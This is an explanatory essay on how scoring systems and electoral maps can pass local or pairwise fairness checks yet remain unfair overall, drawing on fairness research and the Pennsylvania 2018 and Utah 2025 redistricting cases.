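# Gerrymandering individual fairness: how scores and AI evaluations can pass pairwise checks and still be unfair

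## District lines, similar people and checks made two at a time

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral district boundaries to favour one party or group. The word dates from 1812, according to the MIT Election Lab, and combines "salamander" with the name of the Massachusetts governor Elbridge Gerry, who had approved a map with a district shaped like one. Computer scientists have since borrowed it for a problem with scoring systems, the programs that rank job applicants, choose which loan offers people see or estimate risks. Fairness gerrymandering means changing such a system in a way that still satisfies one measure of fairness but makes it worse on another, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

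Individual fairness is one of the measures that can be gerrymandered. It requires a system to give similar people similar results, and an auditor can test for it by comparing people two at a time. Many tests for bias in AI models also compare two cases.

### Fifty voters and three maps

A hypothetical state has 50 voters, of whom 30 support a blue party and 20 a red one. It has five districts of ten voters, and each elects one representative by majority. Bischoff's *Geometry Reveals the Tricks behind Gerrymandering* works through three ways to draw the lines, and Tapp's *Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (2018) uses the same example with the colours reversed.

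| Map | Voters in each district (blue–red) | Seats (blue–red) | Wasted votes (blue–red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6–4 in all five | 5–0 | 0–20 |
| Packed | 9–1 in two, 4–6 in three | 2–3 | 18–2 |
| Sorted | 10–0 in three, 0–10 in two | 3–2 | 12–8 |

Every voter lives in the same place and votes the same way under each map, and every district has ten voters. Yet with 60% of the vote, Blue wins five, two or three seats depending on the map.

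The packed map uses the two standard techniques. Packing crowds a party's voters into a few districts, and cracking spreads the rest too thinly to win elsewhere. The mapmaker packed 18 blue voters into two districts, which blue wins easily, and cracked the other 12 into groups of four across three districts, all of which blue loses. Tapp explains both techniques as ways to make opponents waste votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or if the winner did not need it. Six votes win a district of ten, so blue wastes three in each district it wins and four in each it loses, for a total of 18, while red wastes two. Red cannot win more than three seats, because each takes six votes and red has 20.

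The uniform map is in some ways the more instructive of the two, because it leaves two-fifths of the voters without a representative even though its districts are all alike and none looks rigged.

*Political Districting without Geography* (Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker, 2021) calculates how many seats a mapmaker could give a party if there were two parties, districts had equal populations, and it didn't matter where people lived. A party needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts, so slightly more than a quarter of the voters can be enough to control a legislature. With 41% of the vote, a party could take eight seats out of ten. Real mapmakers have less room because they can't choose where voters live. Roughly 30% of Massachusetts voters are Republican, but they are spread so evenly that nobody following the state's redistricting laws can draw a district Republicans would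 win.

U.S. law requires districts to have equal populations, based on two 1964 Supreme Court rulings, *Reynolds v. Sims* and *Wesberry v. Sanders*. Under this requirement, each congressional district had about 760,000 people after the 2020 census. An official could check a map by comparing the head counts of two districts at a time and passing the map if every pair matches. But comparing head counts can't show which party will win most of the seats, because that depends on how the map distributes each party's voters across all the districts. Adding rules about shape would not prevent gerrymandering, because a skilled mapmaker can pack and crack voters in districts that look neat and square, as the Brennan Center points out in *Gerrymandering Explained* (2021).

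A map can shift the statewide result while barely changing a voter's own district. This happened to William Whitford, a retired law professor in Madison, Wisconsin, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Gill v. Whitford* (2018). He and other Democratic voters challenged the map that the state's Republican legislature had drawn in 2011. In 2012 Republicans won 60 of the 99 Assembly seats with 48.6% of the two-party vote. Whitford's own district was 81.9% Democratic under that map and would have been 82% Democratic under the plaintiffs' proposed alternative. He conceded that the map had not affected the election of a Democrat there. He said the harm was the lost chance of a Democratic majority in the Assembly. The Court sent the case back because the plaintiffs had not proved the kind of personal stake that federal courts require.

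A year later, the Court ruled in *Rucho v. Common Cause* that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. According to the legal site FindLaw's summary of the ruling, each vote must carry equal weight, but parties need not have influence in proportion to their number of supporters. So both legally and mathematically, a map can meet the equal-weight rule for its districts without giving the parties proportional influence.

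A lopsided result does not prove that anybody rigged the map. Wisconsin's Democrats cluster in Milwaukee and Madison, which packs them to some extent before anyone draws a line. The trial court accepted that geography gave Republicans a modest advantage, but found it too small to explain the result. *Packed voters and cracked voters* (2018) concludes that whoever alleges packing or cracking should be able to point to an acceptable alternative map on which the disadvantaged party wins more districts. The Wisconsin plaintiffs had brought such a map, which by their account met all the legal criteria and was almost perfectly balanced between the parties.

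### Equal rates for groups, and what can go wrong inside them

Scoring systems also have a whole and parts, and statistical parity, the best-known test of their fairness, applies to the whole. It holds when the people who receive a given result have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. If women make up 40% of the applicants for a job, they must make up 40% of the people the firm interviews. For numerical scores, *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) uses a version that requires two groups to have the same expected, or average, score. The difference between the two averages is the group gap, and parity means a gap of zero.

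Parity is appealing because an auditor needs only the results and a record of who belongs to which group. But it places no limit on what happens within each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011, usually cited by its 2012 conference date) gave three examples in which parity holds and individuals are still treated unfairly.

The worst of the three is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 20 in each group are strong candidates. The firm interviews the 20 strong men and 20 of the weaker women. Both groups have a selection rate of 20%, so parity holds exactly, but none of the strong women gets an interview. The women who are interviewed will do badly, and the firm can cite their record when it wants to interview fewer women. Dwork and colleagues had heard of a similar practice at firms where auditors counted the minority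 candidates invited to interview but checked less carefully whether the best ones were among them.

In another of their examples, a company shows an advertisement to members of a protected group who are likely to want the product, and to the same proportion of other people, chosen because they are unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but nearly all the clicks come from the protected group. In the remaining example, the unfairness arises without ill will. The most talented students go into engineering in one culture and into finance in another. An employer who recruits only from finance, in equal proportions from both cultures, gets the less talented students from the first and the most talented from the second.

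*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. Imagine 400 applicants: 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. A system accepts only the black men and the white women. It has accepted half of each sex and half of each race, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds nothing wrong, even though every black woman and every white man was rejected. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. They proposed requiring parity for a very large number of subgroups, while Dwork and colleagues had earlier defined fairness at the level of the individual.

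### The condition on pairs

The 2011 paper takes its main example from a newspaper report about credit cards. A tracking network had collected details about visitors to a card company's website, such as where they shopped and roughly what they earned, and the company used them to decide which cards to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues worried that a company could use such a method to steer minorities towards worse offers. They wanted a guarantee for each person that did not depend on trusting the company. Their guiding principle was that the system should classify any two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. *Justice as consistency* is Aristotle's version of the thought, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes. In symbols, the condition is:

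D(Mp, Mq) ≤ d(p, q) for every pair of people p and q.

Let p be Petra and q be Quentin, who have applied for the same accounting job.

The small d is the similarity measure, which sets how different two people are for the purpose at hand. In this example, it runs from 0, for no relevant difference, to 1. Petra has slightly more experience than Quentin and is otherwise much like him, so d(p, q) is 0.1.

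M is the system being tested. In the original definition, it assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome, so Mp might be a 70% chance of an interview for Petra and Mq a 62% chance for Quentin.

The capital D measures how far apart those two results are. With only two possible outcomes, interview or no interview, one natural choice for D is the difference between the chances, here 0.08. Since 0.08 is less than 0.1, the pair passes. If Quentin's chance had been 55%, the difference would have been 0.15 and the pair would have failed. Mathematicians call an inequality of this form a Lipschitz condition. It limits how much results can differ relative to how much people differ.

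The condition uses chances because it would be almost impossible to meet with flat yes-or-no decisions. A yes and a no are at distance 1 from each other, so a firm that invites Petra and turns Quentin away breaks the condition unless the two are as different as people can be. Chances can vary gradually from one applicant to the next. Numerical scores can too, and the condition applies to them directly, with D as the difference between two scores. But Räz points out that a cut-off, the score above which a person is selected, can break the condition even where the scores satisfy it. If Petra scores 0.61 and Quentin 0.59, a cut-off at 0.60 selects Petra and rejects Quentin.

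This condition rules out the unfair cases that parity allowed. A strong woman and an equally strong man are at distance zero, or close to it, on any sensible measure for the job, so a firm cannot guarantee the man an interview and give the woman no chance of one. The same applies to a black man and a black woman with the same qualifications. Unlike parity, the condition sets no requirement on how many people from each group succeed.

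The inequality also allows very different people to receive identical results, because it limits how much two results can differ but sets no minimum difference. As Dwork and colleagues observed, a system that gives everybody the same chance always passes. The definition formally covers every pair, but *The Fairness Field Guide* counts it as a drawback that only similar people are compared. For people who are far apart, the limit is so high that it hardly matters. If Petra is at distance 1 from a third applicant, any two results are allowed.

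The condition is also only as good as the similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to challenge, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Once the measure is fixed, many different systems can satisfy the condition, and the business that does the scoring picks the one that best serves its own interests. Legislatures draw maps in much the same way. The law sets requirements for each district, and the party in power chooses among all the maps that meet them.

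### Testing an AI system with pairs

A pairwise check compares two cases at a time to see whether similar cases were treated similarly. For example, an auditor gives a hiring model the same résumé twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compares the two scores.

The method is older than machine learning. In situation testing, investigators send out two applicants who match in everything but one trait, such as race, and see whether a landlord or employer treats them differently. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that this can count as a kind of individual fairness. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) describes a related idea, counterfactual fairness, as getting the same prediction for a person and for a hypothetical version of that person in another group. Belonging to another group might have changed much else in the person's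 life, so the full definition needs a causal model, while simply swapping a name on a résumé does not.

Testing with pairs of résumés that differ only in the name also avoids the problem with the similarity measure. Hardly anyone would dispute that two such résumés are at distance zero for the job, so the auditor need not decide how many years of experience make up for a missing degree. An AI model is also easier to test this way than a human recruiter, who might notice a repeated résumé.

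Individual fairness is a condition on every pair of people, and 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. An auditor who swaps names, however, tests only the pairs he or she has made up, all of one kind. A model could pass on those and fail on others. This is a familiar sampling problem, and more testing would reduce it.

Testing more pairs would not solve a problem that remains when every pair passes. Dwork and colleagues called their own definition "local" and quoted the economist H. Peyton Young, who held that no invisible hand turns just small-scale decisions into justice at the large scale. Individual fairness compares the distance between two people with the distance between their results. As Räz stresses, it does not cover how results are distributed across the whole population. Räz proved that someone can alter a set of scores to one group's disadvantage without breaking the condition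 for any pair. The packed map similarly disadvantaged the blue voters, even though every district had exactly ten people. An AI system might also pass every pairwise check and still be unfair overall.

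## Pennsylvania 2018: a tidier proposed map with the same partisan result

In 2012, Democratic candidates for the U.S. House won 50.2% of the vote in Pennsylvania and Republicans won 48.8%, but Republicans took 13 of the 18 seats. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) used this election to illustrate a theorem about random changes to maps. The theorem soon became evidence in a lawsuit that the League of Women Voters and a group of voters had brought against the congressional map Republicans passed in 2011. The suit relied on the state constitution's requirement that elections be "free and equal".

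### The rules for a new map

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck the map down on 22 January 2018. Its order in *League of Women Voters of PA et al. v Cmwlth et al* (2018) also set rules for a replacement. Districts had to be compact, contiguous and as equal in population as practicable. They could not divide a county, city, town, borough, township or ward unless equal population required it.

Compactness rules are meant to prevent long, winding districts. The most common measure, the Polsby-Popper score, is 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide about 0.26. The 2011 map scored 0.164. Its seventh district, which people called "Goofy kicking Donald Duck", sprawled across five counties. In one place, only a steak and seafood restaurant connected its parts.

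Jowei Chen, a political scientist, had a computer draw 500 maps that followed only traditional districting rules. According to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's opinion of 7 February, these maps scored between 0.29 and 0.35 for compactness and generally split 12 to 14 counties, compared with 28 for the 2011 map. None had more than ten Republican-leaning districts, while the 2011 map had 13. The justices concluded that the legislature had sacrificed the traditional rules for partisan advantage.

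The justices also called the rules a "floor" and accepted that better software might let mapmakers follow them and still dilute one group's votes. They left that problem for a later case because the 2011 map broke the rules so plainly. Justice Mundy, who dissented, thought this concession undermined the ruling.

### The leaders' proposal

The same month, Mike Turzai, the speaker of the state house, and Joseph Scarnati, the senate's president pro tempore, proposed replacing the 2011 map with one of the kind the justices had in mind. The mathematician Moon Duchin analysed their map for the governor's side, along with the old map and one the governor had proposed. Duchin (2018), in *Outlier analysis for Pennsylvania congressional redistricting*, found that the leaders' map was more compact than the old one and split fewer counties and municipalities.

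She then worked out who would win each district if people voted as they had in the 2010 and 2016 U.S. Senate races, in which Republicans won 51% and 50.7% of the two-party vote. Because the same candidates had run statewide, she did not have to guess how people in uncontested districts would have voted. On both the old map and the proposed one, Democrats would win five of the 18 seats with the 2010 votes, four with the 2016 votes, and five with a weighted average of the two.

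As in Wisconsin, geography could explain some of this. Pennsylvania's Democrats are concentrated in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and Duchin expected even a neutral map to favour Republicans somewhat. To find out how much of the advantage came from the district lines, she compared each map with alternative maps drawn for the same voters in the same places.

### A billion small changes

A set of alternatives like this is called an ensemble: a large number of computer-drawn maps that follow the stated rules and serve as a baseline for judging one map. Duchin's main method for making one was a random walk:

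1. Start with the map under study.
2. Pick a random voting precinct on the border between two districts and move it across the border.
3. Keep the change if the districts are still contiguous, their populations are within 1% of the ideal, and the map is at least as compact as the starting map. In a stricter set of runs, the new map must also split counties no more than the starting map does. If the change breaks a rule, undo it.
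4. Calculate how far the resulting map favours either party.
5. Repeat about 1.07 billion times (2³⁰), then work out what fraction of the maps favour that party more than the starting map does.

The compactness rule matters because most ways of dividing a state into contiguous, equal districts produce very jagged borders. The 1% tolerance is looser than the law, under which mapmakers balance congressional districts to within one person. But moving a whole precinct almost always upsets an exact balance, and Duchin noted that mapmakers usually correct the last small population differences at the end.

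She scored each map in two ways. The mean-median difference is the gap between a party's average vote share across the districts and its share in the middle district. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, as a share of all votes. Higher values here favour Republicans. These are the results of the stricter runs, using the average of the two Senate races:

| Map | Democratic seats | Mean-median difference | Alternatives with a higher one | Efficiency gap | Alternatives with a higher one |
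|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 map | 5 | 6.2% | 1 in 2 million | 21.4% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Leaders' proposal | 5 | 4.6% | 1 in 2.5 million | 21.0% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Governor's proposal | 7 | 3.0% | 12% | 9.9% | 78% |

A mean-median difference of 4.6% implies that Republicans could win half the seats with about 45.4% of the vote, if support shifted evenly across the state. The old map's difference was 6.2%, so the proposed map reduced the skew on this measure. With the 2016 votes alone, however, the difference rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.6%. The efficiency gap barely changed because it closely follows the number of seats each party wins.

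The leaders' map was an extreme outlier even among maps that were at least as compact and split no more counties, so the rules could not explain its advantage for Republicans. The governor's map also favoured Republicans, but so did most of its alternatives. The efficiency gap of the governor's map exceeded the 8% limit that the measure's creators had proposed. Duchin took this as evidence against using a fixed limit without checking the results under other maps of the state.

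Her results were less clear in the looser runs, which ignored county splits. With the averaged votes, 2.3% of the alternatives had a higher mean-median difference than the leaders' map, which is not statistically significant under the theorem she used. Duchin attributed this to the looser rules allowing many more maps, which a billion steps explore less thoroughly. In those runs, the governor's map also showed a mild Democratic tilt on the efficiency gap with both the 2016 and the averaged votes, although she reported no significant effects for that map in her summary.

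### What the theorem proves

A billion maps made this way are not a random sample of all possible maps, because each differs from the previous one by at most a single precinct and the walk can stay close to where it began. After Chikina and her co-authors made about 1.1 trillion steps from the 2011 map, several districts were still in the same general position. So a map that ranks first among nearby maps might be quite ordinary among all the maps the rules allow.

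Their theorem still allows a conclusion. Suppose someone picks a map at random from all the allowed maps and then takes any fixed number of random steps from it. The probability that the first map is among the most skewed fraction ε of the maps on the walk is at most √(2ε). The theorem requires the walk to be reversible, meaning that any sequence of maps is as likely backwards as forwards.

With the 2010 votes, one in two million maps on the walk had a higher mean-median difference than the leaders' proposal:

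ε = 0.0000005, so √(2ε) = √0.000001 = 0.001.

A randomly chosen map would therefore look this extreme at most once in a thousand times. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a map would have to be among the most skewed 0.125% on its walk.

The proof is easiest to follow when the first map is the single most skewed on the walk. Let r be the probability of this. Because the walk is reversible, the steps before a map in the middle behave like the steps after it, so that map has a probability of at least r² of being more skewed than every map before and after it. The same is true at every position on the walk, but only one map can be the most skewed. With k + 1 maps, (k + 1)r² therefore cannot exceed 1, and r is at most 1/√(k + 1). Extending the argument from first place to the top fraction ε gives a bound of √(2ε).

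The square root makes the result much weaker than with a true random sample, where the probability would be about ε. It is needed because we don't know how much of the range of possible maps the walk has covered. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019), in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, got a stronger result by starting two independent walks from the same map. If the map is among the most skewed fraction ε of both walks combined, the limit on the probability falls to 2ε, or one in a million for the same rank.

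Duchin's summary goes further than the theorem. It gives 0.1% as the chance of such a skew if the mapmakers had no partisan intent. The theorem compares the map with a random choice under the stated rules, and people don't draw maps at random. The mapmakers could have had some other aim that the rules left out, but pursuing it would have to have happened to produce a map that favored Republicans more than almost any slightly changed version would.

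### Why near neighbours are informative

Wesley Pegden, one of the theorem's authors, had already testified about the 2011 map. For his report for the voters who sued, *Pennsylvania's Congressional districting is an outlier* (Pegden, 2017), he made about a trillion small changes to the map and found the original more biased than roughly 99.999999% of the maps he encountered. He described its bias as fragile because it "evaporates" when the lines move a little.

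An advantage that comes from geography should largely survive small changes to the lines, because the voters still live in the same places. When random changes quickly wipe out much of a map's advantage, somebody most likely drew the lines with great care. The theorem shows that only a small fraction of allowed maps can have such a fragile bias.

So a local comparison can expose careful tuning. It works here because Pegden and Duchin calculated a statewide measure of skew after every small change. Comparing the populations of two districts doesn't measure statewide skew.

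### The dispute over local outliers

The political scientist Wendy Tam Cho objected to Pegden's claim that the 2011 map was a gross outlier among "all possible districtings" of Pennsylvania. She pointed out that he had examined neither all possible maps nor a representative sample of them (Cho 2017, *Expert Report of Wendy K. Tam Cho*). Even 55 precincts can be divided into six groups in 8.7 × 10³⁹ ways, and Pennsylvania has about 9,000 precincts. A trillion steps can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible maps, and many of the resulting maps are practically the same.

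She also argued that the comparison was unfair to the 2011 map, which had kept 97.3% of municipalities whole and avoided pairing 17 incumbents with one another. Pegden's walk was not required to do either, and his districts could differ in population by 1% or 2%. Pegden replied that the bias fell by half or more during his walks, so evening out the populations afterwards would not restore it. Cho also objected that he had chosen the mean-median difference because it responds to tiny changes, even when they have no political consequence, whereas a count of seats would hardly have moved.

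Duchin's later walks also used single-precinct steps and a 1% tolerance, so parts of this criticism apply to them. But she reported seats too. Across trillions of trials, she saw maps with four to ten Democratic seats, though maps with five were relatively rare and maps with four were "vanishingly rare".

Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo, in *Understanding Significance Tests from a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims*, tested the distinction between local and global outliers on a case small enough to check every map. They divided 25 Florida precincts into three districts and found 927 maps that met their rules. One random walk of 10,000 steps reached 486 of these maps and could never reach the more extreme ones. A map at the edge of that walk's range would count as a local outlier, even though its score was unremarkable among all 927. Another walk alternated between two maps.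 If both had been extreme, the test would not have flagged them.

In *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test*, Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2019) replied that they had emphasised this difference from the start. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo did not dispute the mathematics, and answered in their *Rejoinder* that courts must decide whether the test identifies gerrymandering in the legal sense. The remaining dispute is mostly about wording. The theorem shows that few of all the allowed maps have a bias this fragile, but it does not show that few have a bias this large.

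Chen's 500 maps help estimate the size of the bias because he did not generate them by making small changes to the 2011 map. None had more than ten Republican-leaning districts, while the leaders' proposal had 13 based on the 2010 votes. The comparison is rough because Chen used a different set of elections. Cho also complained that Chen had not described his program in enough detail for others to judge what kind of sample it produced.

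Researchers have since found ways to explore more of the possible maps. Quanta Magazine's *How Math Has Changed the Shape of Gerrymandering* (2023) describes a project in which the mathematician Daryl DeFord and his colleagues found that changing one unit at a time, about ten million times, was far from enough to produce a representative sample. They began reassigning many precincts at once, which made each step slower to compute but let them move much further through the possible maps.

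### Two ways to judge the court's own map

The legislature did not pass a new map in time, so the Pennsylvania Supreme Court adopted its own on 19 February. According to the court's opinion, the map split only 13 counties, and no two districts differed in population by more than one person. The map was at least as compact as those others had submitted.

Whether the court's map was politically neutral depended on the baseline. Compared with Chen's 500 neutral simulations, it seemed to favour Democrats. Nate Cohn of The New York Times made that comparison using statewide results from 2016, and wrote that Democrats had arguably done better on the court's map than on any of the 500 (reproduced in Political Wire, 2018).

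The map still favoured Republicans slightly when judged by whether it treated the parties equally. In another part of Cohn's analysis, carried by Election Law Blog, Democrats won the statewide vote in the average 2016 contest but carried an average of only 8.4 of the 18 districts. Cohn also doubted that the simulations were a realistic baseline, because they often split Pittsburgh, which few human mapmakers would do. In *Assessing Pennsylvania's new congressional map*, written for the electoral reform group FairVote, Landsman (2018) estimated that Democrats would gain one seat over the old map in an evenly divided year and that some Republican bias would remain.

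These baselines conflict because Democrats' concentration in cities disadvantages them on many neutral maps. People who want mapmakers to ignore politics will accept that disadvantage, while those who want the parties treated equally will ask for it to be corrected. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court faced the same choice when it selected the state's next congressional map in 2022. According to WITF's *The 4 reasons the Pennsylvania Supreme Court picked the winning congressional map* (2022), the majority put the traditional rules first but also chose with "awareness of partisan fairness". A dissenting opinion argued that measures of fairness could help prove that a map was a gerrymander but should not control how maps are drawn.

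## Utah 2025: a fairness test in law that passed the more partisan maps

In Pennsylvania, statewide measures showed skew in a map that followed the rules for individual districts. In October 2025, Utah's legislature wrote such a measure into law and set a pass mark for it. Five weeks later a state judge suspended the law, because nearly every map with a Democratic seat failed its main test and most maps without one passed.

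### From Proposition 4 to S.B. 1011

Utah has four seats in the U.S. House. State judge Dianna Gibson found in *Ruling and Order* (2025) that the state's Democrats are concentrated in Salt Lake County and are too few to form a majority in more than one reasonably shaped district. A mapmaker who wants to deny them that one seat has to split them among several districts, a tactic called cracking.

In November 2018, Utah's voters passed Proposition 4, a ballot initiative banning maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party. It ranked the other rules, with equal population first, then few splits of cities and counties, then compactness. Mapmakers had to check for favouritism using the best available scientific methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry", but it did not specify which measures to use. The legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020, and the next year it passed a map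 that split Salt Lake County among four districts.

The League of Women Voters of Utah, a second civic group and several voters sued in state court. Federal courts had stopped hearing claims of partisan gerrymandering after *Rucho*. *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett, 2024) points out that state courts can still hear them and that some states prohibit the practice. How far a court will review a partisan map therefore depends on the state. Pennsylvania's justices relied on a clause about free and equal elections, while Utah's Proposition 4 explicitly banned partisan gerrymandering and gave people a right to sue.

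The Utah Supreme Court strengthened that ban in 2024. It held that the legislature may not impair a government reform that voters pass by initiative unless the change is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Gibson relied on that ruling in August 2025 to restore Proposition 4 and throw out the 2021 map. On 6 October the legislature passed a replacement, Map C, and S.B. 1011, a bill on how to judge whether a map is fair.

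### The three tests

The Utah Legislature's bill, *Redistricting Standards* (2025), uses a partisan index in all three tests. The index is each party's average vote share in the last three elections for president, governor, attorney general, treasurer and auditor.

The partisan bias test estimates how many districts each party would win if the two parties tied statewide. An official works out how far a party's statewide vote share is from 50% and shifts its share in every district by that amount. If Democrats have 40% of the statewide vote, for example, they gain ten points in every district. In a state with four districts, the map passes only if each party then wins exactly two.

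A map fails the second test if its mean-median difference is more than 2%. This is one of the two measures Duchin used in Pennsylvania. With four districts, the median is the average of the vote shares in the two middle districts.

For the third test, a computer generates an ensemble of at least 4,000 maps. The official ranks the districts of each map from a party's worst to its best and averages the party's share at each rank across the ensemble. The official then calculates each map's root-mean-square difference from those averages. A proposed map fails if it is further from the averages than 95% of the ensemble. The official repeats the comparison after removing every map that fails the partisan bias test, and the proposal must pass both times. If the partisan bias test removes mainly one kind of map, the other kind becomes the standard in the second comparison.

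The bill treats a map that passes the ensemble test as not purposefully favouring a party, unless "clear and convincing evidence" shows that it was meant to. The other two tests, with the filtered ensemble, determine whether a map unduly favours a party.

### Four districts

Suppose Democrats have 40% of the vote in a state with four districts of equal turnout. One map gives them a majority in one district, and the other cracks them, splitting their voters among districts so that they have a majority in none.

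| | Map with a Democratic district | Cracked map |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share in each district (%) | 55, 35, 35, 35 | 44, 42, 38, 36 |
| Democratic seats | 1 | 0 |
| Shares after a shift to a tie (%) | 65, 45, 45, 45 | 54, 52, 48, 46 |
| Democratic seats in a tie | 1 | 2 |
| Partisan bias test | Fails | Passes |
| Mean-median difference | 5 points (fails) | 0 points (passes) |

If the statewide vote were tied, Democrats would still win only one seat on the first map, so the test shows a bias against them. On the cracked map they would win two, so it passes, even though they win no seats at their actual level of support. The mean-median test gives the same results. Democrats' average district share is 40% on both maps, but gathering them into one district lowers their share in the others, which lowers the median.

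The efficiency gap, which counts seats at the actual vote rather than a hypothetical one, ranks the maps in the opposite order. When turnout is equal across districts, a party's efficiency gap is (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%). For Democrats, this is −25% + 20% = −5% on the first map and −50% + 20% = −30% on the second.

### Judge Gibson's ruling

On 10 November 2025, Gibson suspended S.B. 1011 and Map C. She found that Andrew Gelman and Gary King, the political scientists who devised the partisan bias test, had limited it to competitive systems, in which each party had won a majority of votes or seats at least once in the previous two decades. Utah's Democrats had not won a majority of the statewide congressional vote in 35 years. A tie, she wrote, is "a condition that simply does not occur in Utah". It was also unclear whether support would shift evenly across districts in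 an election so unlike any recent one.

Scholars already called this problem the "Utah paradox". One of the legislature's experts, Jonathan Katz, had acknowledged in a 2023 paper that Republican lawmakers in Utah would prefer this measure. The legislature had applied the measure only to congressional maps. Its own state house and senate maps would all have failed because they favoured Republicans.

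The ruling gives counts for three sets of computer-drawn maps. Jowei Chen, whose simulations had helped defeat Pennsylvania's 2011 map, drew 10,000 for the plaintiffs. The ALARM Project, a group of political scientists affiliated with Harvard, had published 6,000 in 2021. Sean Trende, an elections analyst the legislature had hired, drew 100,000 in his main set.

| Ensemble | Maps with one Democratic district | Passed partisan bias test | Maps with none | Passed partisan bias test |
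|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 9,993 | 5 (0.05%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| ALARM | 2,724 | 130 (5%) | 3,277 | 3,037 (93%) |
| Trende | 60,399 | 6,734 (11%) | 39,601 | 34,143 (86%) |

The three sets of maps differ widely in how often a neutral process creates a Democratic district, but in all of them the test removes most maps that have one and keeps most that don't. Gibson accepted Chen's description of the test as effectively a filter for Democratic districts. The test also worked against the ranked rules in Proposition 4, since Trende's maps with fewer county splits and more compact districts were more likely to fail. The mean-median test was just as severe, passing only six of Chen's 10,000 maps.

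Trende had drawn Map C by hand, starting from the 2021 map, with precinct-level voting data on his screen. Proposition 4 forbids mapmakers from considering such data. The map passed the partisan bias test and the mean-median test, with a mean-median difference of 1.45. But its least Republican district was 56.1% Republican, higher than the least Republican district in 99.97% of Chen's maps. In nearly all of Chen's maps, northern Salt Lake County anchored a district that was usually 42% to 46% Republican. Map C also failed the bill's unfiltered ensemble test when Chen ran that test with his maps.

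The result of that test depends on who makes the ensemble, and the legislature's experts had made theirs differently. Trende's program ignored the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake. Maps in his main set most often had eight county divisions, while all of Chen's had three, the fewest possible. Nearly half the maps in Trende's main set also contained districts in disconnected pieces. These errors favoured Republicans. Chen explained that lines that ignore counties mix voters almost at random, so each district resembles the state as a whole. When Chen kept only the maps in Trende's set with six or fewer county divisions, Map C failed the ensemble test against those too.

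Michael Barber, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, generated another 50,000 maps for the legislature. He set his program to avoid splitting any county except Salt Lake, where most of the state's Democrats live. About 64% of his maps divided the county among four districts, and fewer than 2% divided it between two, the minimum. The set also contained only 14,668 different maps, and one appeared 113 times in a row.

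Gibson relied on Chen's ensemble instead. In Pennsylvania, Cho had found Chen's description of his program too thin. This time Chen gave the program to the opposing experts, and their lawyers did not confront him with any errors in it. Gibson then adopted the plaintiffs' Map 1, which was one of Chen's 10,000 maps with small adjustments. It had one Democratic-leaning district and an efficiency gap close to zero, while Map C's gap was 11.7% in the Republicans' favour.

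### The legislature's case

Proposition 4 required "measures of partisan symmetry" without saying which ones or how much asymmetry was too much. S.B. 1011 specified both, using arithmetic anyone can repeat. Symmetry means that the two parties would get the same number of seats for the same share of the vote. Katz, a leading authority, testified that partisan bias is the only valid measure of symmetry as he defines it. By this standard, a map on which Republicans win three of four seats when the vote is tied is unequal.

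The legislature's experts also criticized the alternatives. Trende argued that the efficiency gap was unreliable in Utah because Democrats had tended to do better in congressional races than in the statewide races used to calculate it. He thought Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking when they were drawing". Barber objected that Chen's program created a northern Salt Lake County district suspiciously often. He defended the duplicates among his own maps by arguing that maps that follow the rules well deserve more weight. The bill's definition of the method includes resampling, which naturally repeats maps, so the objection to duplicates is weaker than it looks. But some of the repeated maps had oddly shaped districts, and resampling is no justification for leaving out Salt Lake County.

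The same experts gave the judge much of her evidence on the central question. Katz had not studied how the test would work in Utah. He conceded that a pass mark with no margin is not sound political science, and he had written that it "is not reasonable" to treat one state's congressional districts as a whole legislature. Barber's report recommended using several suitable measures together and comparing the results with a neutral ensemble.

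### A near-tie after all

In November 2026, Utah held its first congressional election under Map 1. Democrats won 46.9% of the statewide vote and Republicans 46.4%, according to *How the blue wave would have hit Utah's old congressional map* (Schott, 2026). The parties had not tied in Utah before the ruling, but they nearly did within a year of it.

Democrats still won only one seat. Ben McAdams won the new Salt Lake County district 72% to 25% in early returns, Gehrke (2026) reported in *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress*. Schott re-tallied the votes using the 2021 boundaries and found Democrats ahead in two of the four districts, with margins of no more than three points in all four. Alberty (2026) wrote in *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state* that the court's map may have saved Republicans a seat.

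The partisan bias test correctly predicted what would happen in a tie on a map like Map 1. Its assumption of an even shift, which Gibson had doubted, was also fairly accurate, since Schott found a swing of roughly the same size almost everywhere. Map C had passed the test, so an even shift to a tie would also have given Democrats two of its seats.

The efficiency gap, which Gibson preferred, also depends heavily on which election's votes are used. Assuming equal turnout across districts, Democrats winning one seat in four with half the vote produces a gap of about 25% in the Republicans' favour. The same map had scored almost zero with earlier votes.

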